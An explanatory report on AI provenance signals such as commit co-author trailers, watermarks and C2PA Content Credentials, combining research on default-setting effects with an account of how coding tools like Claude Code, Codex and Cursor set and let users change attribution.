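# Default settings and the disclosure of AI-made content: co-author trailers, watermarks and Content Credentials

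## What are AI provenance signals, and who can switch them off?

An AI provenance signal is a trace attached to content that shows where it came from, including whether an AI system helped make it. It can be a line of text recorded with a change to a computer program, a small logo in the corner of a picture, a hidden pattern in pixels or wording, or a signed record inside a file. A signal gives some evidence of the content's origin, but a missing signal gives very little, because signals can be lost in many ways.

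Several parties affect whether a provenance signal is still there when someone looks for it. The company that builds an AI tool chooses the default, which is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Photo editors, code-hosting sites and social networks may then keep the signal or remove it. In some countries, the law affects one or more of these steps.

### How each signal works, and how it gets lost

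The co-author trailer comes from programming, where most people keep their work in git, a program that records a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message explaining it, and a trailer is a line at the end of that message in the form "label: value". GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* (2018) announced that the code-hosting site would recognise lines labelled "Co-authored-by", so that everyone who had written something together could get credit on the pull request (the page for a proposed change) and in their own contribution graphs. The makers of AI coding tools later adopted the line. In Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, the manual for the company's programming agent, the standard commit message ends with "Generated with Claude Code", followed by a "Co-Authored-By" line that gives the model's name and an Anthropic email address.

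That line is plain text with no signature, and git does not check whether the named contributor did anything, so anyone who can edit the message can delete the trailer or add a false one. After Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, VS Code, in April 2026, the editor added "Co-authored-by: Copilot" even to commits that programmers had written without Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as It's FOSS reports in *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*. Microsoft reversed the change.

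A trailer can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Many projects "squash" a contribution when they accept it, replacing its series of small commits with one commit and one message. The hosting site proposes the text of that message. GitLab's default is only the title of the proposed change, according to its *Commit message templates*, so every trailer is lost unless the project has edited the template. A request on GitLab's issue tracker, *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message*, is for software that would collect the lines, remove duplicates and put them back. GitHub, by contrast, proposes the original title and message, including any trailer, if the contribution has a single commit. For longer contributions, it gathers the co-author lines into a draft that the person merging can edit. Even so, GitHub warns that squashing loses information about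 who authored the original commits.

A visible label is a mark that a person can see without any tool, such as the small sparkle that Google's Gemini app puts on its pictures. California law calls this a "manifest disclosure", and calls a mark that only software can read a "latent disclosure". The person who holds the file can also see a visible label, and can remove it. Before Google made the sparkle optional in August 2026, users who wanted a clean picture often cropped it out or erased it in an editor, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*.

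A watermark here means a pattern that the tool builds into the text, image, sound or video itself and that people normally cannot perceive. OpenAI puts Google's SynthID watermark into its images and audio. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive a change of file format. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark in text from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, stays with the words when someone pastes them into another program, though translation, paraphrase or heavy editing can destroy it and very short passages contain too little text for a reliable reading. A watermark generally carries less information than a written record, and only someone with the matching detector can read it.

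Content Credentials are written records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of more than 300 organisations and individuals. The standard calls each record a "manifest", a term unrelated to California's manifest disclosure, which is a visible one. A manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, for example that a certain program created it or that someone edited it. The claim connects those statements to the signer, and the claim signature seals the whole manifest. Two assertions are compulsory: a list of the actions performed on the file, and a "hard binding". The binding is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's bytes and that changes if any of the bytes it covers change.

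The tool that made the file signs this record with a private key, a secret number only the signer holds. The reader's software later recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one, checks the signature, and looks up whether the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted parties. If everything matches, the software can show a badge along with the file's history, including a field that identifies any step an AI system performed. The check shows that a trusted signer made these statements about this file and that nobody has altered either since, but it doesn't show that the statements are true, even though the badge may suggest it.

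C2PA calls the record tamper-evident, but this doesn't cover deletion. If someone alters the picture and leaves the record in place, the change can be detected because the hash no longer matches. But a file whose record has been deleted looks like any file that never had a credential. C2PA confirms in its explainer that people can remove the metadata ("Yes it can").

Most of the damage probably involves no bad intent. The working group's 2025 paper acknowledges that platforms that do not support the standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials, often just by making a smaller copy of an image, although the explainer's outline of the process shows the record passing through social media intact. The proposed remedy is a "durable" credential, every part of which is optional. The tool stores a copy of the record in an online repository and hides an identifier for it in the picture as a watermark,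 so that software can find the record again. If there is no watermark, software can search using a fingerprint computed from the picture's general appearance, but this finds near matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

### One image and one commit, from tool to reader

When someone generates a picture with Gemini, Google writes a SynthID watermark and Content Credentials into the file and offers no setting to turn off either. Users can turn off the visible sparkle with the Media Watermark setting, but this affects only pictures made after the change. They can also crop out the sparkle, and a screenshot of the picture won't contain the Content Credentials.

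If the user then opens the picture in an editing program, what happens to its credential depends on the program's maker. An editor that supports the standard writes a new credential that lists the earlier picture as the "parent". An editor that does not may leave an old record that no longer matches the file, or drop the record. The social network makes a similar choice for everything that passes through its servers, and its users have little say. One reason OpenAI gives for having its own tools certified under the C2PA scheme is that provenance "only works if it survives beyond the first platform".

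Finally, the maker of the reader's app decides whether to show any provenance signal. If the app shows nothing, the reader has to suspect the picture is AI-made, save it, upload it to Gemini and ask. That works for this picture because Google's tool made it. Other companies have begun to embed SynthID, but Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, so a picture from ChatGPT has to be checked with OpenAI's tool.

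Suppose a programmer has Claude Code repair a login page and commit the result. Anthropic has the tool add a co-author trailer by default. The programmer can remove it by setting the attribution text to an empty string or, in newer versions, to "false", according to the personal site VelvetShark. The site's instructions include the line "No more explaining to your team" about an AI assistant in the list of authors, which hints at why people remove the trailer. Having to explain is one form of the disclosure penalty, the loss of trust or credit people suffer for saying they used AI.

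Projects and companies can also control whether Claude Code adds the trailer. A settings file that a project shares with its contributors overrides their personal preferences, though each contributor can override it on their own machine. Settings that a company's administrator deploys override all others, so an administrator can lock the trailer on or off for a whole workforce. But the lock covers only what Claude Code writes, and a programmer can ordinarily still edit the commit message in git before sharing it.

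From there the commit goes to the programmer's code editor, which may add its own trailer, as VS Code did, and then to the hosting site, where the project's maintainers choose whether to squash and which template to use. If the trailer is still there, GitHub shows co-authors by name, and readers don't have to upload anything to see them.

The same commit may also carry a text watermark, which Anthropic says covers Claude Code's output whatever the trailer setting. The company's free public checker examines files but not text, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*. Text detection is open only to selected bodies such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. So the programmer can remove the trailer, which is the signal a colleague could read.

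### The four states of a setting

Seen from the user's side, a signal is in one of four states.

| State | What it means | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked on | The tool adds the signal and gives the user no way to turn it off | The watermark in Claude's text | Rewrite the text until the pattern fades |
| On with an opt-out | The tool adds the signal until the user turns it off | Claude Code's co-author trailer | Empty the attribution setting |
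| Off with an opt-in | The tool adds the signal only if the user asks | A visible mark on a ChatGPT image | Ask for one in the prompt |
| Absent | The tool has no such signal | A watermark in ChatGPT's text, as of August 2026 | Write a disclosure by hand |

The last entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI listed signals only for images and audio, but described marking text as a goal.

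Whether a signal can be switched off depends on the signal, the user and the place, so it makes little sense to call a whole product "marked" or "unmarked". A Gemini picture has two signals that are locked on and a third, the visible mark, that has an opt-out. In Flow, Google's film-making tool, the visible mark may also be locked on for users in India, South Korea and Vietnam, where Tom's Guide reports that it is automatic. Even a signal that is locked on may sometimes be missing. PPC Land correctly reports that Claude's text watermark does not depend on region, account type or any compliance setting, but Anthropic says that several of its older models may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes certain controls over how the model picks its words, such as the "temperature", which sets how random the choice is. A developer could use these controls to avoid the watermark, although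 they were not designed as an opt-out.

### Two claims about what decides

Two explanations compete for why some AI-made content carries a signal and some does not.

The first argument is that default settings largely determine how much AI-made content is marked, because few people change them. If this is right, changing one default should immediately change the amount of marked content, with no change in the law, and few users should switch it back. The natural measure is the opt-out rate, the share of users who turn off a signal that is on by default. But this rate counts users, not pieces of content. If one user in ten opts out, and those users write half of all commits, then half of all commits lose their co-author trailer.

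The rival claim is that legal duties determine whether companies mark AI-made content, because a company that gains little from a mark leaves it out until the law requires it. If so, signals should appear around the dates when duties begin, and in the places where they apply. The timing fits, at least in part. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, duties under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market. Anthropic committed to marking from launch any model released in the EU on or after 2 August.

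A third possibility is that a law works by fixing the default. *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* (Ticong, 2026) reports that European rules prompted Claude's marks, but that Anthropic applies the marks worldwide. The law therefore affects a user in Brazil who has never heard of the AI Act, because Claude now watermarks that user's text by default.

The Act places duties on two groups, which provides a way to tell these accounts apart. Providers, the firms that supply AI systems, must ensure that outputs carry machine-readable marks. Deployers, the people and firms that use those systems professionally, must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. A provider can build the mark into its product once, and users then pass it on without trying, whereas labelling depends on many separate deployers remembering to do it. If law works mainly through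 defaults, the providers' marks should spread quickly after August 2026 and the deployers' labels much more slowly, but if it works on people directly, both should become more common.

Google's treatment of the sparkle looks like an early case of the first pattern, though users' dislike of the mark may explain part of it. On 14 August 2026, twelve days after the European duties began, Google made the visible sparkle optional but kept the machine-readable marks locked on. According to the announcement that TechRadar reproduces, the sparkle stays mandatory only in countries whose law requires it.

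## How strongly do defaults shape what people do?

The claim that default settings decide how much AI-made content carries a provenance signal rests on an older finding that most people keep whatever option applies when they do nothing. Economists and psychologists have measured this for more than two decades, mostly outside software. They usually find a large effect, but it varies a great deal from one choice to another. It also tends to shrink when researchers follow people for longer or measure the outcome the default was meant to change, not just the setting.

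### Retirement saving and organ donation

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that had stopped requiring new employees to ask to join its 401(k), a retirement account that many American employers run and employees pay into from their wages. Instead, the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default, although the economic terms of the plan stayed the same.

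In a well-known 2003 study of organ donation, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. Another read that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% stayed donors. In a third group, which had to choose without any default, 79% agreed. Everyone could change their answer with one click, so the effort of responding can't explain much of the gap.

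Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In explicit-consent countries, people are organ donors only if they register, while in presumed-consent countries, they are donors unless they register an objection. The consent rate was between 4% and 28% in the four explicit-consent countries and between 86% and almost 100% in the presumed-consent countries. The Netherlands, with a population of fewer than 16 million, had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its consent rate had not changed.

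These percentages are easy to misread. Austria's 99.98% counts everyone who had not filed an objection, including people who had never thought about the question. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, calls the psychologist Dan Ariely's presentation of the chart misleading, especially the axis label "Effective Consent Percentage". Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains of a "confused story" that has misled even Daniel Kahneman. The chart is good evidence that few people file a form, but much weaker evidence of how many want to donate, and it doesn't directly measure how many organs reach patients.

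A provenance signal that a tool adds by default may not reflect a user's decision to disclose AI use. A default co-author trailer, for example, shows only that the user has not turned it off.

Johnson and Goldstein found a far smaller effect on actual donations than the gap of nearly 60 points in consent. Using data from 1991 to 2001, and allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated that presumed consent raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. That is still a lot of lives, but a default on a register only starts a long process, and in most countries the family can refuse whatever the law presumes. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of presumed-consent policies, describes the rule as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospitals and staff that recover organs.

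It may also matter whether a person made the choice themselves. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012, where organ recovery rates for medically suitable brain-dead patients were 33 to 44 percentage points higher if the patient had registered as a donor. Registered donors and their families probably differ from other people, so registration may not cause the whole difference. Still, a family that knows a relative registered has learned something about that person's wishes that it can't learn from a default.

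### How large is the average effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was d = 0.68, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). This is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. In yes-or-no choices, which are the most similar to a switch in a settings menu, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

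Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were statistically indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative, meaning that fewer people took the option when it was preselected. Around 98% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this may be because people hold firmer views about the environment. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) contrasts these mixed results with an earlier description of default effects as "both powerful and law-like", and tests whether the time people take over a decision is one of the limits.

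Studies of "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, are easier to publish when they find an effect, so an average over published work may be too high. In 2022, a team led by Stephanie Mertens pooled 447 effects of nudges, including defaults, from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Two replies in the same journal disputed that average within months.

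*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by combining many statistical models. The models differ in whether they assume nudges have an effect and in which results they assume go unpublished, and those that predicted the data better get more weight. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and found an average of about zero.

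Mertens's team had grouped defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, in a category called "structure". For this category, the correction by Maier and colleagues cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of plausible values from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence for and against an effect was almost evenly balanced. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The correction weakens the case for defaults but doesn't settle it, and it doesn't estimate their effect separately from that of the other nudges in the category.

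Jachimowicz and colleagues had also tested for publication bias and reached the opposite conclusion. Their method looks for gaps in the pattern of results and fills them in. It suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, which would put the true average at 0.80. They warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. I² statistics of 98% make any single correction doubtful, so it would be unwise to rely on the 0.80.

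Data Colada, a blog on research methods, raises the more basic objection that averaging such different interventions makes little sense. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds a technical reason to distrust the near-zero averages. Both corrections assume that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must push people the wrong way. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the corrections imply that researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. It is also possible that most nudges have a small effect, a few have a large one, and hardly any backfire. The published data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

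Assuming the models are right, Replication Index averaged only the effects that go in the intended direction and got 0.26 from one model and 0.44 from the other. The second explanation seems more plausible for defaults, because a preselected option does sometimes put people off, but it would be strange if that happened half the time.

Government trials avoid the problem of missing results, because the researchers can see every trial. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers all the trials run since 2015 by two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for American federal and local government. In its main sample of 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a comparable set of academic papers. The academic studies were much smaller, with a median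 of 484 people in each treatment group against about 10,000, and a small study produces a statistically significant result only if its estimate happens to be large. In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by those small samples.

DellaVigna and Linos's study doesn't support applying the same discount to defaults, which would cut 27 points to four or five. They left default changes out of their main analysis because the nudge units had tried only two, both in one trial. They mostly measured the effects of letters, emails and reminders. They say 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural science can do, partly because the units had limited freedom to change defaults.

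Retirement saving is a better test because researchers can follow the effects of a default over years. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. The method earlier researchers would naturally have used put the gain in saving at 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues found a gain of 0.6% when they counted everything that happened later.

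Some of the loss is specific to pensions. People change jobs, forfeit employer contributions they haven't yet earned, and cash out 42% of their balances when they leave. But two of the reasons would apply to almost any default. Employees without automatic enrolment gradually signed up and raised their own contributions, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third, compared with about 85% in an influential earlier study. Among plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was steadier, at around 60%. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their sample were more likely to notice the date of each increase. The same default can therefore have quite different effects in different firms, perhaps because of something as small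 as a reminder.

### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three causes for the influence of defaults, which can operate together. The first is effort, since it takes time to change a setting and to work out what one wants. The second is that people take the default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. The third is that the default becomes a reference point, so people treat the preselected option as something they already have and see the alternative in terms of what they would lose.

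Each cause implies a different way to weaken a default. If effort matters most, a default should lose its effect once changing it takes a single click. If people are following a recommendation, the effect depends on who set the default and whether people trust them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted their source. A default's effect as a reference point is harder to weaken, because it influences what people think about and in what order.

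Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to measure all three in one experiment. They asked people to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or more expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. The contractor would swap the bulbs at no extra cost. Before choosing, participants wrote down every thought they had about the decision. Afterwards, they rated how much ease and the contractor's apparent wishes had influenced them. Of the 209 participants, 190 gave usable answers.

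When the contractor had already fitted incandescent bulbs, 44% of people kept them, but only 20% asked for them when fluorescent bulbs were in place. People's written thoughts predicted who kept the default, but their ratings of ease and of the contractor's wishes did not. People tended to list the advantages of the installed bulb first, and to list more of them. Among those whose thoughts leaned towards the fluorescent, 6% chose the incandescent, compared with 54% of the rest. Once Dinner and colleagues accounted for the order or content of the thoughts, the default had no clear remaining effect. In a later experiment, they weakened the default's effect by changing the order in which people listed their thoughts.

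This is good evidence that a reference point can produce a default effect by itself, but weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, since the contractor in the story did all the work. For their meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design drew on each cause. Defaults that looked like recommendations or like the existing state of affairs had larger effects, and ease made no measurable difference. But few of the studies made opting out hard, so the meta-analysis is also weak evidence about effort. Governments sometimes do make it hard. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Johnson and Goldstein thought such obstacles partly explained why the gap between countries was larger than the one in their experiment.

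Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which a one-off cost of about $250 for changing a pension contribution is enough to explain why so many employees delay changing theirs.

All three causes may apply to provenance signals. A user who would rather not have a watermark may not bother to look for the setting (effort), or may assume the company had a good legal reason to turn it on (recommendation). The reference point could work for or against the default. Someone who has used git for fifteen years sees a commit message without a trailer as normal and the new line as an intrusion, even though the tool treats the line as the default.

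### Cookie banners, tracking prompts and search engines

People make many software choices in a second or two, often just to get something off the screen. Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking files, are a convenient way to study this. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues showed different banners to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Designs that steered visitors towards accepting had a large effect, and the team estimated that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies if every box started out empty. In a 2020 experiment with only 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse with more clicks.

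In April 2021, Apple replaced a default with a prompt. iPhone apps had been able to track users across other companies' apps and websites unless the user found the setting that limited it, but since iOS 14.5 they have had to ask first. About a year later, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that roughly a quarter of users worldwide agreed to tracking, while AppsFlyer, another analytics firm, estimated that nearly half of those who saw the prompt did. Both figures are well below the share who had left tracking on when it was the default, which means that many of those people had not been expressing a preference.

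Evidence on search engines is mixed. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied Americans who search the web on desktop computers. When they required Google users to choose a search engine, most still chose Google, and Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points of market share. But when they changed users' default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back, which the researchers attributed to lasting inattention. Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Defaults can therefore keep people using something they would not have chosen if asked, and can also change their preferences by giving them experience of something new.

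There is little data on how often people change ordinary settings. The usability consultant Jared Spool reported in 2011 that fewer than 5% of the Microsoft Word users who sent in their settings files had changed any settings. His survey was informal and relied on volunteers, and few people have strong feelings about a word processor's defaults.

### A simple model

These findings suggest that people change a setting only if they know it exists and changing it is worth the effort to them. So the share of users who change a setting is the share who know of it, multiplied by the share of those people for whom the change is worth the effort.

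In an invented example, a tool ships with a provenance signal switched on, 60% of its users know about the setting, and 25% of those care enough to turn it off. The opt-out rate is then 15% (0.60 × 0.25), so 85% of users keep the signal. If the same tool ships with the signal off, 60% again know about the setting, and 20% of those care enough to turn it on, only 12% of users (0.60 × 0.20) have the signal.

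The share of users with the signal differs by 73 percentage points between the two cases, even though their preferences are the same. The difference consists of the people who would do nothing either way. About 40% of users don't know about the setting. Among the 60% who do, a quarter would turn the signal off and a fifth would turn it on. The other 55% of them, or 33% of all users, don't care enough to do either. Together, the two groups who do nothing make up 73% of users. In general, if *k* is the share who know about the setting, *a* the share of them who would turn the signal off and *b* the share who would turn it on, the default decides the outcome for 1 − *k*(*a* + *b*) of users.

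The formula also shows what makes a default weak. It loses its power as more people know about the setting and as more of them care, in either direction. Here are four versions of the invented case:

| Case | Know of the setting | Of those, change it | Users with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships on | 60% | 25% turn it off | 85% |
| Ships off | 60% | 20% turn it on | 12% |
| Ships on, and a popular guide explains how to remove it | 80% | 40% turn it off | 68% |
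| Ships on, and most users dislike it | 90% | 80% turn it off | 28% |

A 15% opt-out rate could mean that 60% of users know about the setting and a quarter of them object, or that 15% know and all of them object. In the second case, a single news story about the setting could quickly lead many more users to opt out. Telling the two cases apart requires asking users whether they know about the setting, as well as counting how many have changed it.

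### When the model fails

In the model, the gain from changing a setting is the same whatever the default. But if people read a default as a recommendation, or come to see it as normal, the default changes the gain too. A user who would have turned a signal off may decide that it is probably there for a reason. In that case, a company could not measure the 25% and the 20% under one default and assume they hold under the other. The default would have a larger effect than the model predicts, or a smaller one if users distrust the company and take its default as a reason to object.

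The arithmetic still holds when people have strong preferences, but the usual expectation that they will stick with the default becomes unreliable. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about it. In the study by Choi and colleagues, more than half of the employees refused an automatic increase that took money out of their pay. Because of the disclosure penalty, a default that reveals AI use may be closer to that case than to a default font in a word processor. But people put up with a default they dislike if they would lose enough by leaving it. In Britain, the minimum pension contribution rose from 2% to 5% to 8% of income with no significant rise in opt-outs, but the employer's contribution, which anyone opting out gives up, rose as well.

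The model also does not fit a setting that one administrator controls for many people. Suppose that 200 of the invented tool's 1,000 users work for one company. If its administrator turns the signal off, 680 of the other 800 users still keep it, so the share with the signal falls from 85% to 68%. If the administrator locks the signal on, the share rises to 88%. Turning it off lowers the share by 17 points, more than the 15 points lost when all 1,000 users choose for themselves, and the administrator may have done it because of legal risk or for no particular reason.

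Someone who reads in a guide that an empty string in a settings file removes the co-author trailer learns both that the setting exists and how to change it. The effort of changing it may soon fall further, since a user can ask a coding agent to edit its own settings. A tool's opt-out rate in its first month can therefore be a poor forecast of the rate in its second year.

Finally, the model counts users, so it can misstate how much content carries the signal. If the 15% who opt out in the first case each make five times as much as everyone else, they produce 75 of every 160 items, and only 53% of the content carries the signal. This is likely to happen with co-author trailers, because the programmers who commit the most code with an AI tool are also the most likely to have read its settings.

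## Who decides whether a coding tool signs its commits?

If most people leave a setting alone, whoever picks a coding tool's default largely determines how many of its users' commits disclose AI help. The tool's maker normally picks it, and makers have chosen different defaults. Most of the products in the table are agents, programs that edit files and run commands by themselves. Some run on the programmer's own computer, while cloud agents work in the background on the vendor's servers.

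| Tool | What it adds if the user does nothing | State of the signal | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A co-author trailer, and a line in the pull request description | On with an opt-out | Change the `attribution` setting, or tell Claude in writing |
| Codex command-line tool (May 2026) | Probably nothing | Off with an opt-in | Turn on the `codex_git_commit` feature |
| Cursor's agent on the user's computer (June 2026) | A "Made-with: Cursor" trailer | On with an opt-out | Use the switch under Settings > Agents > Attribution |
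| Cursor's cloud agent (June 2026) | Cursor as author, the user as co-author | Locked on | Rewrite the commit afterwards |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (March 2026) | Copilot as author, the user as co-author, and a link to the session log | On, with no switch in GitHub's announcement | Rewrite the commit afterwards |
| VS Code (since version 1.119) | Nothing | Off with an opt-in | Change the `git.addAICoAuthor` setting |

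Both cloud agents sign as the author, while the tools on the programmer's own machine add a trailer at most. Part of the reason may be that Git takes the author's name from the settings of the machine that makes the commit. On a laptop, those settings contain the programmer's name, but on a vendor's server the vendor has to supply one. GitHub gives a different reason in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), saying that it is easier to identify the agent's code and the person who started the task when Copilot is the author and the human is the co-author.

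### Claude Code and Codex

According to Anthropic's current settings reference, Claude Code's trailer names the model that made the commit, such as Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Code can't confirm the exact version, it writes only "Claude". If the programmer is using another company's model, it writes "Claude Code". By default, the words "Generated with Claude Code", with a link to the product's website, now go in the pull request description instead of the commit message. Cloud and remote-control sessions also add a link to the session.

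Claude Code used to control both the co-author trailer and the pull request text with one yes-or-no setting, `includeCoAuthoredBy`. Version 2.0.62 replaced it with `attribution`, which sets each text separately. A "false" in the old setting still turns both off, but only until the user sets either of the new texts. Claude Code then ignores the old value and uses the default for whichever text is unset. So a programmer who had turned both off, and now writes only a custom line for pull requests, gets the co-author trailer back.

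The short way to remove everything is to set `attribution` to "false", which requires version 2.1.281 or later. Older versions reject the value and skip the whole settings file, so the trailer stays and the user's other preferences in that file stop working. VelvetShark therefore recommends a longer form for any settings file that a team shares.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added no attribution to its commits until 2026. Someone studying AI-assisted contributions asked on OpenAI's forum why Codex commits seemed to carry none (*Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*). Claude's commits often had a trailer, and Copilot's were recognisable from the author's name or email address. OpenAI merged support for a trailer on 17 February 2026, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026).

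Vaughan writes that Codex now adds "Co-authored-by: Codex" unless the user changes the `commit_attribution` setting. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* says this setting replaces the trailer's text or, if left empty, removes the trailer. But according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, the setting does nothing unless the `codex_git_commit` feature is on, and the sample sets that feature to "false". The sample's values for other features generally match the defaults in the reference, so the trailer is probably off by default. Either OpenAI changed the default after Vaughan wrote in March, or Vaughan overlooked the feature switch.

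The setting's location also matters. Vaughan points out that Claude Code's option appears in a settings menu in its VS Code extension, while a Codex user has to know the name of a line in a configuration file. When trailers are off by default, a setting that is hard to find probably keeps the share of commits with a trailer low, even among people who would be happy to have one.

### Instructions, scripts and detection

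In Claude Code and Codex, the model writes the trailer as part of the commit message, following an instruction that the software puts in its prompt. OpenAI's developers had first tried a git hook, a script that git runs automatically at a set point, which would have edited the message after the model wrote it. Vaughan reports that models follow the instruction reliably but not always.

This method lets users opt out in plain language, without knowing that a setting exists. Claude Code instructs Claude to put the user's own instructions about attribution ahead of the default lines, so a sentence such as "don't add a co-author" in a project's instruction file is normally enough.

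Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, seems to add its trailer outside the model's control. In the March 2026 forum thread *Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer*, one user had given the agent written instructions not to mention Cursor in commits, but the line appeared anyway. Another deleted the trailer from the command Cursor displayed for approval and ran the edited command, but found that Cursor had put the line back. A third asked the agent to remove it about six times before the agent gave up and suggested a script.

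A hook is the most dependable way to add a line, but it can't detect who wrote the code. Vaughan offers one for companies that need a complete record, and warns that it marks every commit, including those made without AI. VS Code has a harder task than the agents because people also type their own code in it, so it has to detect whether AI contributed. In April 2026, that detection went wrong.

Instructing the model to add a trailer sometimes leaves AI-written code without one, while a hook also adds trailers to human-written code. For a programmer whose employer forbids AI tools, a wrongly added trailer is much worse than a missing one.

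### What an employer can lock

When an administrator locks Claude Code's attribution text for a whole company, the programmer's written instructions no longer take priority, so a sentence in an instruction file should not remove a trailer that the company requires.

In Codex, an administrator can forbid the trailer more easily than require it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which are restored at the next start. Requirements can fix the value of any feature switch, presumably including `codex_git_commit`. If a company fixes that switch at "false", users can't restore the trailer through their personal settings.

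If the company instead fixes the switch at "true", a programmer could still empty the trailer's text for the rest of a session. The text is a separate setting, `commit_attribution`, which the company can supply as a managed default. OpenAI doesn't name it among the settings that requirements can fix, and Vaughan also found it missing from the list in March. Requirements distributed through OpenAI's servers can also fail to apply, because Codex starts without them if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy.

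Vaughan suggests putting the trailer setting in a configuration file inside the project, so that every contributor gets the same behaviour and any change to the setting goes through code review. Codex loads such a file only if the user has marked the project as trusted. A team that wants a firmer guarantee has to use a hook.

### Cursor turns its trailer on

Early in 2026, Cursor began adding "Co-authored-by: Cursor" to commits that its agent made. In the forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a user of version 2.4 complained that they could find no way to remove the line. A staff member replied that there was a switch under Attribution in the settings, which the user hadn't known about despite wanting to opt out.

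Many of the objections were about consent. Users complained that the change was sudden and came with little documentation, and several said it should have been opt-in. Removing the line from existing commits meant rewriting the project's history, commit by commit, which one user expected to take an evening. Others worried that an unfamiliar co-author in a private project might raise questions in a security audit, and one user thought the line would be embarrassing in a contribution to an open-source project whose maintainers dislike AI.

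Some commenters defended the feature. One programmer wanted to see how Cursor was affecting the company's code and to trace bad code to poor use of AI. Another liked not having to ask every colleague to turn the trailer on. A third disliked Cursor's version but thought that opting out should be difficult if a tool recorded the origin of code properly. The opening complaint received 17 likes and the most-liked defence received four, though a thread with that title mostly attracts people who are already annoyed.

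Cursor kept the default. Its staff said it offered a switch because some users want to track AI's contributions and others prefer clean messages, and they updated the documentation to make the switch easier to find. By March the trailer read "Made-with: Cursor". Some users reported that it still appeared after they had turned off attribution for both commits and pull requests. One of them fixed this by manually editing the configuration file of Cursor's command-line tool, and warned that the tool reverses the edit if the user asks the AI to make it.

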